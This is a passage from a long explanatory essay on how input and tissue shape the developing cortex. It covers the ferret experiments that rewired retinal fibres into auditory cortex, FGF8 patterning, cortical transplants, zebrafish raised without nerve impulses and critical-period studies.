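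In the 1988 experiment, Sur, Garraghty and Roe reduced both main targets of the retina, the superior colliculus and the lateral geniculate nucleus. They also cut the brachium of the inferior colliculus, the tract that carries most auditory signals to the medial geniculate nucleus. Some retinal fibres then grew into the medial geniculate nucleus, which sent its own fibres to the auditory cortex as usual. Later experiments varied the surgery. In *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, Mao and Pallas (2013) describe burning away the upper layers of the left superior colliculus and the core of the inferior colliculus on both sides, then cutting the left brachium, all within 24 hours of birth.

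Angelucci traced the retinal fibres and found that more of them arrive when the surgery removes more of the auditory input. Later work in Sur's laboratory examined gene activity in the two relays. Losing its input did not change the molecular profile that distinguishes the medial geniculate nucleus from the lateral one, but it did create conditions that let nearby axons grow in. The empty space is permissive in the sense introduced earlier, because it lets the retinal fibres in without determining how they are arranged.

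Even at this first stop, the arrangement of the retinal fibres seems to depend on both the fibres and their target. Fibres from the two eyes normally form separate layers in the lateral geniculate nucleus. In *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues (1997) found that they form scattered clusters in the medial geniculate nucleus instead. The clusters start out diffuse and overlapping, then separate by eye over the same period as the layers normally do, so Angelucci and colleagues attribute the separation to the retinal fibres. They attribute the clusters' shape, size and orientation to the target, because these match the branches of the auditory relay cells, and the clusters line up as fibres from the inferior colliculus normally would. Later work in Sur's laboratory found that the retinal fibres also use a gradient of ephrins,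 the chemical markers described earlier, that is already present in the auditory relay.

The rewiring is far from complete. In many of these ferrets, the lateral geniculate nucleus survives and V1 still receives visual signals. The auditory cortex also still responds to some sound, and its visual cells sit in large clusters surrounded by stretches of A1 that do not respond to light.

### Cells that respond to light

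The 1988 study established that the new pathway carries visual signals. Some cells in the medial geniculate nucleus and in A1 responded to electrical stimulation of the optic chiasm, and some responded to visual stimuli. Three years earlier, Frost and Métin had reported that cells in the primary and secondary touch cortex of rewired hamsters responded to light.

Two years later Roe, Pallas and colleagues reported a map of visual space in rewired A1. This is surprising because A1 normally maps only one dimension, sound frequency. Cells along any line at right angles to the frequency axis respond best to the same frequency, and fibres from one point in the medial geniculate nucleus spread out along such a line. This spread does no harm to hearing because it stays within one frequency, but with visual input it should smear each point of the retina over a long strip of cortex.

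Something must therefore sort the signals along the strip. In preliminary tracing in rewired ferrets, Angelucci found that the fibres from the thalamus spread as widely as in normal animals, so their overall layout does not explain the sorting. It most likely depends on the strengths of individual connections or on the wiring inside A1. Either could adjust through the kind of Hebbian learning described in the previous section, because neighbouring points on the retina tend to be active together.

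*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) compared single cells in rewired A1 with cells in normal V1. The A1 cells had larger receptive fields, responded less well to visual stimuli, and took longer to respond to electrical stimulation of their inputs. But they were about as selective as V1 cells for the tilt of an edge and its direction of motion. V1 contains simple cells and complex cells. Both respond best to edges of a particular tilt, but complex cells' responses depend less on exactly where the edge falls. Rewired A1 contained both kinds, and cells with no preferred tilt, in much the same proportions as V1.

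The rewired A1 cells do not get this selectivity from the thalamus. Angelucci reports that visual cells in the medial geniculate nucleus of these ferrets have round receptive fields with no preferred tilt, and that each responds to only one eye. Cells in A1 prefer particular tilts and can respond to both eyes. The auditory cortex must be combining its inputs into edge detectors, as V1 does with input from cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which also have round receptive fields.

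### An orientation map in auditory cortex

Cells that prefer edges of a particular orientation form a map in ferret V1, but in some rodents they are scattered across V1 at random. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) looked for such a map in rewired A1. They used 17 adult ferrets, six of which had undergone the surgery as newborns. Most of the measurements used optical imaging. Active cortex reflects slightly less light, so a camera over the exposed brain could record which patches darkened while the ferret viewed gratings of various tilts.

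Rewired A1 had an orientation map, and at some points the patches that responded best to each orientation met like the vanes of a pinwheel. The maps were reliable: when Sharma and colleagues built two from alternate blocks of trials, the preferred angle at each pixel differed between them by about 8.5 degrees on average, almost the same as in V1. In two normal ferrets, none of the visual patterns they tried produced any signal from A1.

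They also recorded from 42 single cells in rewired A1 and 48 in normal V1. The A1 cells preferred tilts close to those of the patches they sat in, and were as sharply tuned as the V1 cells. They found equally sharp tuning in 31 cells in the anterior auditory field, a neighbouring area that also receives fibres from the auditory thalamus and had its own orientation map. Average firing rates were nearly the same too, at 13.7 spikes per second in rewired A1 and 14.2 in V1, which seems to conflict with the weaker responses that Roe and colleagues had reported. This may be because Sharma and colleagues had already used imaging to find the visually active patches before they recorded, and Mao and Pallas note that visual inputs to the rewired cortex are sparse.

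The layout of the map was less like V1. Rewired A1 had about a quarter as many pinwheel centres for its area, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. Cells can evidently be sharply tuned even when the map is less orderly. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment that found the opposite, in which artificial stimulation of a ferret's optic nerve left V1 cells poorly tuned but the orientation map indistinguishable from normal. The stimulation started late in development, so the map may already have formed.

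### The wiring inside the auditory cortex

Cells in the upper layers of cortex send long horizontal fibres to other cells in the same area. In V1 these fibres form patches and mostly link cells that respond most strongly to lines of the same tilt. In a normal A1 they form a band along the line of equal frequency. Nobody had operated on the cortex of the rewired ferrets, so any change in these fibres would have to come from the input from the thalamus.

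Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot, waited for it to travel back along the fibres, and mapped the cells it reached. They did this in rewired A1, in V1 (six animals) and in normal A1 (three animals). The main results of their imaging and tracing were as follows.

| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | 4.5 | 1.1 | no visual signal |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
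| Size of the connected region (mm) | 4.8 × 1.7 | 4.0 × 2.9 | 3.2 × 2.4 |
| Direction of its long axis | side to side | side to side | front to back |
| Regularity of the patches | highest | in between | lowest |

The horizontal fibres in rewired A1 also followed its new map. When the injection fell almost wholly inside a patch for one tilt, the cells it labelled tended to lie in other patches for the same tilt. The correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.47 when the injection fell mostly outside such a patch. In V1, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.44.

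Rewired A1 fell between normal A1 and V1 in the length of the connected region and in how tightly its cells clumped together, but it did not differ significantly from either. The direction of the long axis is less certain than it appears in the table. In 1996, Angelucci found that the connections in rewired A1 were more symmetrical than in normal A1 and that their long axis pointed in no consistent direction. Both studies found that the normal auditory pattern was gone, but they differ on how closely the new one resembled V1's.

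Sharma and colleagues concluded that the pattern of activity has an instructive role in building these circuits. Testing this by closing an animal's eyes has the same weakness as silencing its retinas, and most such experiments also begin after an orientation map has formed. Rewiring supplies a different pattern of activity before the horizontal fibres start to grow.

But the pattern may not have come from anything the ferrets saw. Ferrets are born with their eyes closed, and in a rewired ferret the retinal waves described earlier would reach the auditory cortex. Sharma and colleagues did not rear any rewired ferrets in darkness, so they could not determine how much of the new map came from the waves and how much from visual scenes.

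### What the rewired ferrets did when they saw a light

An auditory cortex with edge detectors might still produce sensations of sound. According to the old idea of labelled lines, each sensory area produces its own kind of sensation, whatever activates it. Georgia State University explains this with the example of pressing gently on a closed eyelid, which makes people see flashes without any light. If the idea is right, a rewired ferret should experience light as sound.

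Pallas began a behavioural test of this idea as a postdoctoral researcher in Sur's laboratory, and Laurie von Melchner completed it. The results came out in 2000, alongside those of Sharma and colleagues. The experimenters rewired only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, so a light on one side reaches the normal visual cortex and a light on the other side reaches the rewired hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the test. The experimenters train the ferret to go left when it sees a light on its normal side and right when it hears a sound. Then they show it a light on the rewired side. The ferret should go right if the light seems more like a sound, and left if it seems more like the lights it was trained on.

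The ferrets went left, but the signals might have been getting through by some ordinary visual route, so the experimenters also destroyed parts of the brain. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces the scores of one ferret. Before any further damage, the ferret responded well to both sounds and lights. Destroying the lateral geniculate nucleus and the lateral posterior nucleus, the two visual relays in the thalamus, made no significant difference. The lateral posterior nucleus was important to rule out because, as Angelucci notes, removing the superior colliculus also sends extra retinal fibres there. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired A1, the ferret's responses to light fell sharply, but its responses to sound did not, presumably because the auditory cortex in the other hemisphere was intact.

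The rewired pathway allowed the ferrets to detect that a light had come on and to tell gratings with broader stripes from gratings with finer ones. They could not resolve stripes as fine as the normal visual pathway can, which fits the larger receptive fields that Roe and colleagues had found.

The lesions are strong evidence that the ferrets used A1 to respond to light. It is much less clear what their choice of left over right shows about their experience. The test gave them two options, so going left shows only that they grouped the new light with other lights and not with sounds. They may have had several reasons to do so. Each ferret had lived with the rewired pathway since infancy. Its signals would have changed whenever the animal turned its head or closed its eyes, as signals from the normal side did, and an object crossing in front of the animal would have activated first one hemisphere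 and then the other. The rest of the brain therefore had ample opportunity to learn that activity in this part of A1 went with seeing. An adult whose auditory cortex suddenly received visual signals would lack that history and might well experience them as sounds.

Where signals enter the brain still matters in at least one respect. Later work in Sur's laboratory used fear conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts something unpleasant. Animals learned about a visual signal differently when it travelled through the auditory pathway. The researchers interpreted this as the auditory pathway shaping how its input is processed, through its connections to other parts of the brain. In both the ferrets and the later animals, the rewiring gave an auditory relay a new input but left its outputs going to their usual targets.

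### The cost to hearing

The auditory cortex of a rewired ferret still responds to sound, but it processes sound less precisely when it also takes on vision. Mao and Pallas report from their earlier work that its cells respond to a broader range of sound frequencies than normal and that its frequency map is less orderly.

One plausible cause was a shortage of inhibition. Cortical cells sharpen their neighbours' tuning by suppressing them, and cortex that has lost its input usually reduces this suppression, which makes it more sensitive to the remaining input. To test this, Mao and Pallas recorded from 41 sound-responsive cells in seven normal ferrets. In five rewired ferrets, they recorded from 55 cells that responded to sound and 24 multisensory cells, which either responded to both senses or had their response to one sense altered by the other. They then gave the cells a local dose of gabazine,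 a drug that blocks the receptors for GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter.

Mao and Pallas found more inhibition in the rewired ferrets than in normal ones. Gabazine increased the cells' responses and broadened their tuning more than in normal animals, and other rewired ferrets had higher levels of the enzyme that makes GABA. Some auditory cells began to respond to visual input after the drug took effect. The auditory cortex had apparently been suppressing part of its visual input, so the visual responses recorded in earlier studies may understate how much reaches it.

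The cause of the extra inhibition is less clear. Mao and Pallas compared the rewired ferrets with ferrets that had no surgery, but the rewired ferrets had both lost auditory fibres and gained retinal ones, so either change could explain the difference. The increase suggests that the retinal fibres were responsible, since losing input usually lowers inhibition. Testing ferrets with the same damage to the auditory pathway but no retinal fibres in the auditory thalamus would separate the two explanations.

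### Three criteria for reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer argue that reorganisation, in which a brain area takes on a genuinely new function, does not happen at any age. They regard most of the famous examples as the brain strengthening connections that were already there. For instance, when mice lose the patch of cortex for one whisker, the neighbouring cells that seem to take over its job were already responding to that whisker before the damage. The ferrets are the hardest case to reconcile with their view, and they discuss it first.

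They set three criteria. The area must gain an input it does not normally have and perform a computation it does not normally perform, and the new input and computation must both matter for the animal's behavior.

On the first criterion, they accept that the ferrets' A1 has a new input but stress that surgeons created it, by a procedure that "would never occur through spontaneous plasticity mechanisms". A similar result might still arise without the procedure. *Aberrant retinal projections in congenitally deaf mice* (Hunt, 2005) describes misplaced retinal fibres in animals that were simply born deaf. In the opposite direction, Izraeli (2002) removed the eyes of newborn hamsters and found that sound came to activate visual targets, even though no cut had been made to redirect auditory fibres.

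Another doubt about the first criterion is that visual input to the auditory cortex may not be new. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15% to 20% of neurons in the primary auditory areas of normal ferrets are sensitive to visual stimuli, and around half or more in higher auditory areas. The ferrets were anaesthetised and had never had any behavioural training, so neither attention nor learned tasks can explain this sensitivity. Rewiring probably does more than amplify these existing responses. Those responses were too weak to show up when Sharma and colleagues imaged A1 in normal ferrets, and they don't explain why cells in the auditory thalamus, where the surgery delivers the new fibres, respond to light in rewired ferrets. Still, the claim that A1 receives no visual signals in normal ferrets is too strong to use as a premise.

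Makin and Krakauer grant that the orientation map looks like a new computation. Their main objection concerns the third criterion. The behavioural test required the ferrets to notice a light, which does not take cells that prefer tilted edges, so the test does not show that the orientation map was useful to them. Makin and Krakauer think A1 was performing a generic operation, detecting a signal, on an unusual input. Primary sensory areas share a basic design in which layer 4 receives input from the thalamus, excitatory loops amplify it and inhibition sharpens it, so it is not very surprising that one area can stand in for another. Makin and Krakauer leave open whether the result would have been the same if the retinal fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks that design.

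The experimenters had suggested something similar in their own paper, that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Georgia State University, where Pallas later worked, also describes the circuits in different cortical areas as very similar in its account of the study. So the two sides agree on more than the title *Against cortical reorganisation* implies.

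The objection about behaviour is partly fair. Distinguishing broad stripes from fine ones takes more than detection, and Makin and Krakauer do not discuss that result, but the task does not obviously need orientation-selective cells. The missing experiment is to train rewired ferrets to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones using only the rewired half of their visual field, and then destroy A1. If they could tell the stripes apart before A1 was destroyed but not after, the third criterion would be met.

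Makin and Krakauer's account of the second criterion depends on what one means by a computation. Suppose a camera app learns to recognise faces and is then retrained, with the same code, on car number plates. One could say that it still performs the same computation, because the learning procedure has not changed, or that it performs a new one, because it now gives different outputs for the same pictures. In the notation from the first section, Makin and Krakauer's generic operation belongs to the architecture and the learning rule, A and U, while the orientation map that Sharma and colleagues found belongs to the learned state, W. W can change while A and U stay the same, because the same architecture and learning rule produce a different learned state from different input.

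The anatomy does count against Makin and Krakauer's broader claim that apparent reorganisation comes from strengthening connections that already exist. The horizontal fibres in rewired A1 formed three times as many patches as in normal A1 and linked cells according to the tilt of an edge, a property that sounds do not have. That is hard to describe as strengthening an existing circuit. But the surgery took place before these fibres had grown, so A1 never had an auditory pattern of horizontal connections to give up. The ferrets therefore show that a young area can organise itself in more than one way, but not whether a mature area can abandon one organisation for another. Most of the human cases that Makin and Krakauer go on to criticise concern the question about mature areas or a loss of input without any new nerve pathway.

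### What the surgery changed and what it left alone

The comparison between rewired and normal A1 is the cleaner of the two that these studies make. Both are auditory cortex, with the same genetic patterning, the same layers and cell types, and presumably the same rules for strengthening connections. Both also receive fibres from the same part of the thalamus, which makes the ferrets more informative than the eyeless monkeys that Rakic and O'Leary disagreed about, whose thalamic relay had shrunk. This shared source also makes it unlikely that thalamic fibres changed the cortex through contact or chemical signals, as they may do at the border of V1. The fibres that touch the cortex in rewired ferrets are the usual auditory ones, and the later work in Sur's laboratory found that the auditory relay keeps its molecular profile after losing its normal input. Activity therefore most likely carried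 the influence that made the auditory pattern more visual.

Still, the surgery may have changed the amount of activity as well as its pattern, because it removed much of the normal auditory input. It also damaged the midbrain. These side effects could plausibly disturb the auditory map, but they would not by themselves produce patches of cells tuned to the tilt of an edge.

Comparing rewired A1 with V1 is harder, because they differ in their input as well as their tissue. V1 gets most of its signals from two classes of retinal output cell, X and Y cells, whereas rewired A1 seems to get most of its signals from a third class, W cells, which have small bodies and slow fibres. Sharma and colleagues cite an anatomical study from their own laboratory as evidence to the contrary, so the proportions are uncertain. If W cells do predominate, rewired A1 receives a different selection of signals about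 the same scene than V1 does, and probably fewer of them.

Rewired A1 has a quarter of V1's pinwheel density, larger patches, larger receptive fields and lower acuity. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the differences in the map and the horizontal connections reflect limits on how much activity can change cortex already committed to being auditory. But sparse input from W cells might produce some of the same differences in an ordinary V1. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to give V1 only the signals that rewired A1 receives and see whether its map came out equally coarse.

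The similarities are easier to interpret, since they appeared despite the differences in tissue and fibre type. But the two areas of ferret cortex share most of their architecture, so the similarities don't show that visual input would produce an orientation map in any other kind of tissue.

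## Changing the cortical tissue and leaving the senses alone

In the rewired ferrets, surgeons sent new signals to an area of cortex and left its tissue alone. Other researchers have left the eyes, ears and skin intact and altered the cortex instead, either by changing the molecules that lay out its areas or by moving a piece of it to a new place. If input alone shaped the cortex, changing the molecules would make no difference, and a transplanted piece would develop into whatever normally forms at its new position.

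### Molecules that position the areas

Before thalamic fibres reach the cortex, small groups of cells at its edges release signalling proteins that spread through the tissue. One of them, FGF8, comes from the front end, so its concentration falls towards the back. *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action* describes how, in the dividing cells that will produce the cortex's neurons, FGF8 increases the activity of the gene Sp8 and decreases that of Emx2 and COUP-TFI, which promote the development of areas further back. All three genes code for transcription factors, proteins that control other genes, so the mixture of these proteins in a cell depends on its distance from the front. Pax6, another transcription factor, also forms a gradient, with its highest levels towards the front.

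Altering these gradients moves or resizes the areas. Mice with extra Emx2 have a larger V1 than normal, and mice with less have a smaller one. Side effects can make such results hard to interpret. When researchers first removed COUP-TFI (also known as NR2F1) from the whole mouse, they described a cortex without areas. But thalamic fibres had failed to reach layer 4 in these mice and the cells there had died, so the loss of areas could have been a side effect. According to *Structural and Functional Aspects of the Neurodevelopmental Gene NR2F1*, mice that lack the gene only in the cortex still have all their sensory areas, though much smaller ones.

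In *Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map*, Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori (2003) review their 2001 experiments, in which they altered FGF8 itself. They used electric pulses to get DNA into the cortex of mouse embryos, then examined the finished map after the mice were born. The touch cortex is the easiest part of the map to recognise because it contains barrels. Each barrel is a cluster of layer 4 cells that receives signals mainly from one whisker, and the barrels are arranged in the same rows as the whiskers on the face.

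Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the frontal areas and pushed the barrels into the back half of the cortex. A protein that soaks up FGF8 had the opposite effect. When Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori added a source of FGF8 at the back, some mice grew extra barrels, and in several cases these formed a second whisker map, apparently a mirror image of the first. One would expect a mirror image if cells detect their position from the concentration of FGF8, which now rose towards both ends. In UChicago Medicine's *A new model of cerebral cortex development* (2001), Grove suggests that evolution could have added new areas in a similar way, by changing the signalling of a single protein.

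These mice had ordinary whiskers, and their thalamus seemed to have the usual number of whisker clusters, so changing the tissue was enough to create a new touch area. But the new area depended on input. Touch fibres from the thalamus had grown into it, and in preliminary work, burning whisker follicles removed barrels from both maps. The simplest reading is that FGF8 made this tissue receptive to touch fibres, which brought the whisker layout with them. Changing the tissue also changed the signals it received. Later experiments with FGF8 produced a second V1 that responded to visual stimuli.

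Some of the molecular pattern forms without thalamic fibres. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori describe mutant mice whose thalamic connections are disrupted but whose cortex still develops the patterns of gene activity that foreshadow the borders between areas. Pieces of cortex removed from an embryo as the first neurons are forming can also switch on a marker of touch cortex in the right place. But in mice with 80% less FGF8, gene activity at birth had shifted forward while the thalamic fibres were laid out almost normally, so the two don't always shift together. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori's explanation is that signals along the route guide the fibres at first and signals in the cortex take over later.

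### Visual cortex that grew barrels

In 1991, Bradley Schlaggar and O'Leary transplanted visual cortex from late-stage rat embryos into the touch cortex of newborn rats. Touch fibres from the thalamus grew into the transplants, and the transplanted cells arranged themselves into barrels, which visual cortex does not normally have. O'Leary and Brent Stanfield had already found that transplants can also adopt the outgoing connections of their new position. Visual cells moved to the sensorimotor region kept fibres to the spinal cord that they would have lost in visual cortex.

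This result is compatible with the FGF8 experiments because the two kinds of experiment intervene at different points. Changing FGF8 affects which fibres a patch of cortex attracts. In a transplant, the surgeon puts the tissue where touch fibres are about to arrive, so the experiment tests only whether visual tissue can organise itself around them. It can, at least at that age. Barrels are also just one of the criteria for calling something touch cortex, and their presence doesn't show whether the cells had the gene activity of touch cortex or processed touch normally.

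The number of barrels depends on the fibres too. *A mutant with bilateral whisker to barrel inputs unveils somatosensory mapping rules* describes mice with a wiring fault in the hindbrain, so that each half of the cortex receives whisker signals from both sides of the face instead of one. Their main whisker map had about 52 large barrels instead of 33, in eight rows instead of five, and each barrel had less than half the usual area.

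Young cells can even integrate into a mature cortex. In *Transplanted embryonic neurons integrate into adult neocortical circuits*, researchers killed selected cells in the upper layers of V1 in adult mice and replaced them with embryonic cortical cells, which survived and developed into upper-layer cells. But this experiment was about replacing lost neurons and did not test whether cells already committed to one sense would switch to another.

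### Thalamic fibres and the identity of cortical cells

O'Leary's laboratory later tested the thalamus's role in mice by deleting the fibres that run from the lateral geniculate nucleus to the cortex (Chou, Babot and colleagues, *Geniculocortical input drives genetic distinctions between primary and higher-order visual areas*). According to the Salk Institute's *Salk scientists discover previously unknown requirement for brain development* (2013), the connection was lost only after early cortical development was complete. The visual region kept its size and position, but V1 and the higher visual areas did not become distinct from each other. O'Leary compares the cortex to a house in which genes determine which rooms are bedrooms and thalamic input determines which one is the master bedroom.

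The mouse result fits what Qian and colleagues suspect about human fetuses, that thalamic fibres help to set the border of V1. But as evidence about input statistics, it has the same weakness. The mice lost the fibres completely, along with any contact, chemical signals and firing they provided, so the result cannot show which of these the cortex needed.

A more informative test is to replace one set of fibres with another. Pouchelon, Gambino and colleagues did this in mice in 2014, in *Modality-specific thalamocortical inputs instruct the identity of postsynaptic L4 neurons*. Layer 4 of the primary touch area normally receives touch signals through fibres from the ventrobasal nucleus, while layer 4 of the secondary touch area receives pain signals through fibres from the posterior nucleus. The researchers bred mice whose ventrobasal cells die within days of birth. Fibres from the posterior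 nucleus then grew into layer 4 of the primary area and formed working synapses there.

The cells that the new fibres reached changed their gene activity. In these cells, 62 of 74 genes characteristic of layer 4 in the primary area became less active, and 50 of 74 characteristic of layer 4 in the secondary area became more active. A comparison with mice that had no thalamic fibres in the cortex showed that some of these changes came from losing the old fibres and others from gaining the new ones. The cells were still recognisably layer 4 cells, but Pouchelon and colleagues describe their identity as intermediate between the two areas and compare it to the hybrid tissue in Rakic's eyeless monkeys.

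The cells still responded to the whiskers, but less reliably, and unlike in normal mice, they also responded to an injection of capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn. The mice slipped more often when walking on a grid and flicked their tails away from heat sooner. So the new input affected behaviour, though the loss of a whole touch relay must account for much of the clumsiness. Timing also mattered, because the other fibres did not move in when Pouchelon and colleagues destroyed the ventrobasal nucleus ten days after birth.

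"Instruct" in the title of this work means that the type of fibre affects what the cell becomes, not that the pattern of firing does. Fibres from the two nuclei differ in their molecules as well as in the signals they carry, and this experiment changed both.

The cortex also influences its connections with the thalamus. *Higher-order thalamocortical circuits are specified by embryonic cortical progenitor types* reports that the kind of dividing cell a cortical neuron comes from helps determine which thalamic circuits it joins. In *The Logic of Thalamic Inputs onto the Molecular Taxonomy of Cortical Neurons*, Ge, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced connections in the visual cortex of mice and found that different thalamic inputs go to characteristic sets of molecularly distinct cells. Because they studied normal wiring, their results don't show whether cells attract particular fibres, fibres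 change the cells they reach, or both.

### Is activity the body generates a kind of input?

Fibres from the thalamus are active well before an animal can see. Pallas explains that the transmitter acetylcholine, and later glutamate, drives the retinal waves described earlier. Because the visual pathway keeps neighbouring points together, each wave activates neighbouring cells at every stage. Once the eyes open, the waves fade and visual signals replace them.

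Such early activity may also influence the size of cortical areas. In *Prenatal thalamic waves regulate cortical area size prior to sensory processing*, researchers removed both eyes from mouse embryos before retinal fibres had reached the thalamus. V1 was 33% smaller than normal and the primary touch area about 14% larger, while A1 did not change. The mice would not have seen anything before birth anyway, so they lost no visual experience. The researchers attribute this kind of adjustment to waves of spontaneous activity in the thalamus, although removing the eyes also removes the retinal fibres.

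There is a good case for counting these waves as input. A Hebbian synapse responds to firing, whatever caused it, and a wave contains some of the same regularities as a visual scene. Without the waves, we also could not describe what a young V1 is learning from.

The argument against counting retinal waves as input is that they carry no information about the animal's surroundings. A ferret has much the same waves whether it will grow up in a forest or a laboratory, because the waves come from the structure of the retina, which comes largely from genes. If the waves count as input, then "input shapes the cortex" can be true of an animal whose surroundings contributed nothing. The genome would have specified the result indirectly, by building a generator of training examples instead of a finished circuit.

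Both sides are right, but about different learners. For V1, a retinal wave is input, since it arrives from outside V1 and its statistics can shape the connections there. For the whole animal, the wave is part of the starting equipment. The ferret experiments support the claim that input to a cortical area matters, but not that the animal's experience does, because nobody reared the rewired ferrets in the dark.

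### Zebrafish raised without nerve impulses

Testing whether circuits need either sights or waves would require silencing the whole nervous system while it develops and then switching it on. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) did this in zebrafish in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*. A young zebrafish turns and swims along with moving surroundings, which keeps it in place in a stream. On their first day in the light, fish raised in total darkness followed the motion almost as well as other fish, with 94.9% of their turns in the right direction compared with 96.7%.

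Barabási and colleagues then kept fish in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons use to fire, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. The treatment began before spontaneous activity starts and covered the period when the visual circuits form. They then washed out the drug, kept the fish in the dark between tests, and measured their turns.

| Time since the drug was washed out | Turns in the right direction (median) |
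|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 55% |
| 2 hours | 75% |
| 6 hours | 89% |
| 24 hours | 93% |
| Fish never given the drug | 96% |

The slow improvement could mean that the drug was wearing off, or that the fish were quickly learning what they had missed. To tell these apart, Barabási and colleagues recorded brain activity in three of the fish as they woke for the first time. If the circuits were learning, cells should have responded to any movement at first and only gradually come to prefer one direction. Instead, they preferred a direction as soon as they began responding. Fish that had been under the drug for only an hour recovered in the same way, but sooner.

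The treated fish, however, never swam more than half as often as the others, and their turns were still slightly less accurate after a day. Many had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders. Barabási and colleagues think these defects contributed to the reduced swimming but allow that the circuits that set the swimming rhythm may need activity to mature. Tricaine also leaves some signalling intact, including the spontaneous release of transmitters and calcium signals that don't depend on firing, so "absence of developmental activity" in the title means the absence of nerve impulses.

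Other zebrafish studies support the same conclusion about the basic wiring but find that experience affects how well it works. *Retina-derived signals control pace of neurogenesis in visual brain areas* describes fish raised without the cells that connect the eye to the brain. When the researchers used light to activate the neurons that normally detect prey, four of seven of these fish made the tail movement that starts a hunt, compared with five of seven normal fish, though its timing varied more. But *Experience-dependent development of visual sensitivity in larval zebrafish* reports that the response to moving surroundings grew stronger between the fifth and seventh days in fish that could see, and hardly changed in fish without visual experience. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* reports that removing the eyes delayed the spatial pattern of spontaneous activity in the fish's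 main visual centre. The pattern then became nearly normal, but there were lasting changes in how strongly cells' activity was correlated.

It is unclear how far this applies to cortex. Fish have no neocortex, and zebrafish need to hold their place in a current within days of hatching, so natural selection would have favored an innate reflex for it. Barabási and colleagues cite mouse embryos in which no neuron could release transmitter normally, yet whose brains looked anatomically normal down to the fine structure. But normal anatomy is weak evidence that the cells would have had the right tuning.

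Their argument about competition applies to most experiments, which silence or alter one source of signals and leave its neighbours active, so the neighbours can take over. The resulting damage shows that unequal activity can distort a circuit, but not that the circuit needed activity to form. Barabási and colleagues include the ferret rewiring experiments in this category. Competition alone does not explain the orientation map in the ferrets' auditory cortex, since something still had to organise the visual signals after they took over. But because of competition, A1's response to abnormal input is poor evidence of how much a normal A1 relies on its usual input.

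### What follows the tissue and what follows the input

In *Patterning and Plasticity of the Cerebral Cortex*, Sur and Rubenstein describe these influences as acting in sequence, with molecular gradients first producing rough areas and activity then refining them. The experiments above fit that sequence if we distinguish the arrival of particular fibres from the signals they carry.

| Feature | Follows mainly | Basis |
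|---|---|---|
| Order and rough position of areas | the tissue | areas shift when FGF8 changes |
| Size of an area | both | altered gradients; eyes removed before birth |
| Identity as layer 4 | the tissue | unchanged when thalamic fibres are swapped |
| Difference between V1 and higher visual areas | arriving fibres | lost when the fibres are missing |
| Finer identity of layer 4 cells | arriving fibres, in part | Pouchelon and colleagues' mice |
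| Number and layout of barrels | arriving fibres | transplants; mice with whisker signals from both sides |
| Orientation map in rewired A1 | probably the pattern of activity | the rewired ferrets |

Only the last row provides much evidence about input statistics. The barrels are weaker evidence because touch fibres could arrive already sorted by whisker. The cortex would then be copying an anatomical layout and would not need to learn anything from the signals.

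Comparisons between species point to a similar division. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* compares the mouse, the ghost bat and an opossum, whose cortical sheets are about the same size. The areas for touch, hearing and vision lie in similar relative positions in all three, but touch has the largest share in the mouse, hearing is enlarged in the echolocating bat, and vision dominates in the opossum. Either the animals' genes or their senses could explain these different proportions. However, losing its eyes at birth doesn't change an opossum's genes, yet its visual cortex shrinks, and touch and hearing take over part of the space.

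## Raising animals on altered input and restoring a sense late

The experiments so far changed either the brain's wiring or its tissue. Other experiments have changed only what an animal sees or hears as it grows up. Doctors do something similar when they give sight or hearing to a child who has never had it, and these cases show how much the child's age at the time matters.

### One closed eye and a world of stripes

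In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel stitched one eye of newborn kittens shut just before it would have opened, and kept it closed for several months. When they reopened the eye, the kittens saw very poorly with it, and the vast majority of their V1 cells responded only to the other eye. The same procedure changed an adult cat's V1 far less. This became the standard example of a critical period, and of one input taking over another's cortex. Makin and Krakauer accept the data but not the claim that one input took over the other's cortex. Most V1 cells in a normal kitten already respond to both eyes to some extent, so the closure may only have changed the balance between two existing connections.

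Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that researchers have been wrong to focus on how strongly a cell favours one eye, because this isn't known to affect what the animal can do. A cell that seems to respond to only one eye may still help the animal judge depth. In their view, vision mainly builds cells that prefer the same feature through both eyes. In mice, responses to the eye on the opposite side of the head mature largely without vision, while responses to the eye on the same side need it. In recordings that followed individual cells for weeks, many gained input from the second eye, then lost input from one eye if the two didn't match.

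Their review also describes a ferret experiment that helps distinguish instructive from permissive input. In ferrets kept in complete darkness, cells in the upper layers of V1 become fairly selective for the tilt of an edge, though less so than in normal adults. This selectivity fails to mature if the ferrets live in the light with both eyelids stitched shut, so that only a blur gets through. Layer 4 cells develop their tuning in both conditions. Blurred input is therefore worse for the upper-layer cells than no input, which would be odd if vision only supplied activity the cells needed.

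Stripe rearing changes the pattern more selectively. Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer (1999), in *Influence of experience on orientation maps in cat visual cortex*, raised kittens in surroundings with stripes of a single tilt and then imaged V1. Cells preferring that tilt took up to twice the area of cells preferring the tilt at right angles to it, and some cells had apparently shifted their preference. But the map still contained every tilt, including those the kittens had never seen. A learner that starts from random patterns, like Olshausen and Field's program, could not have learned those unseen tilts from the same input.

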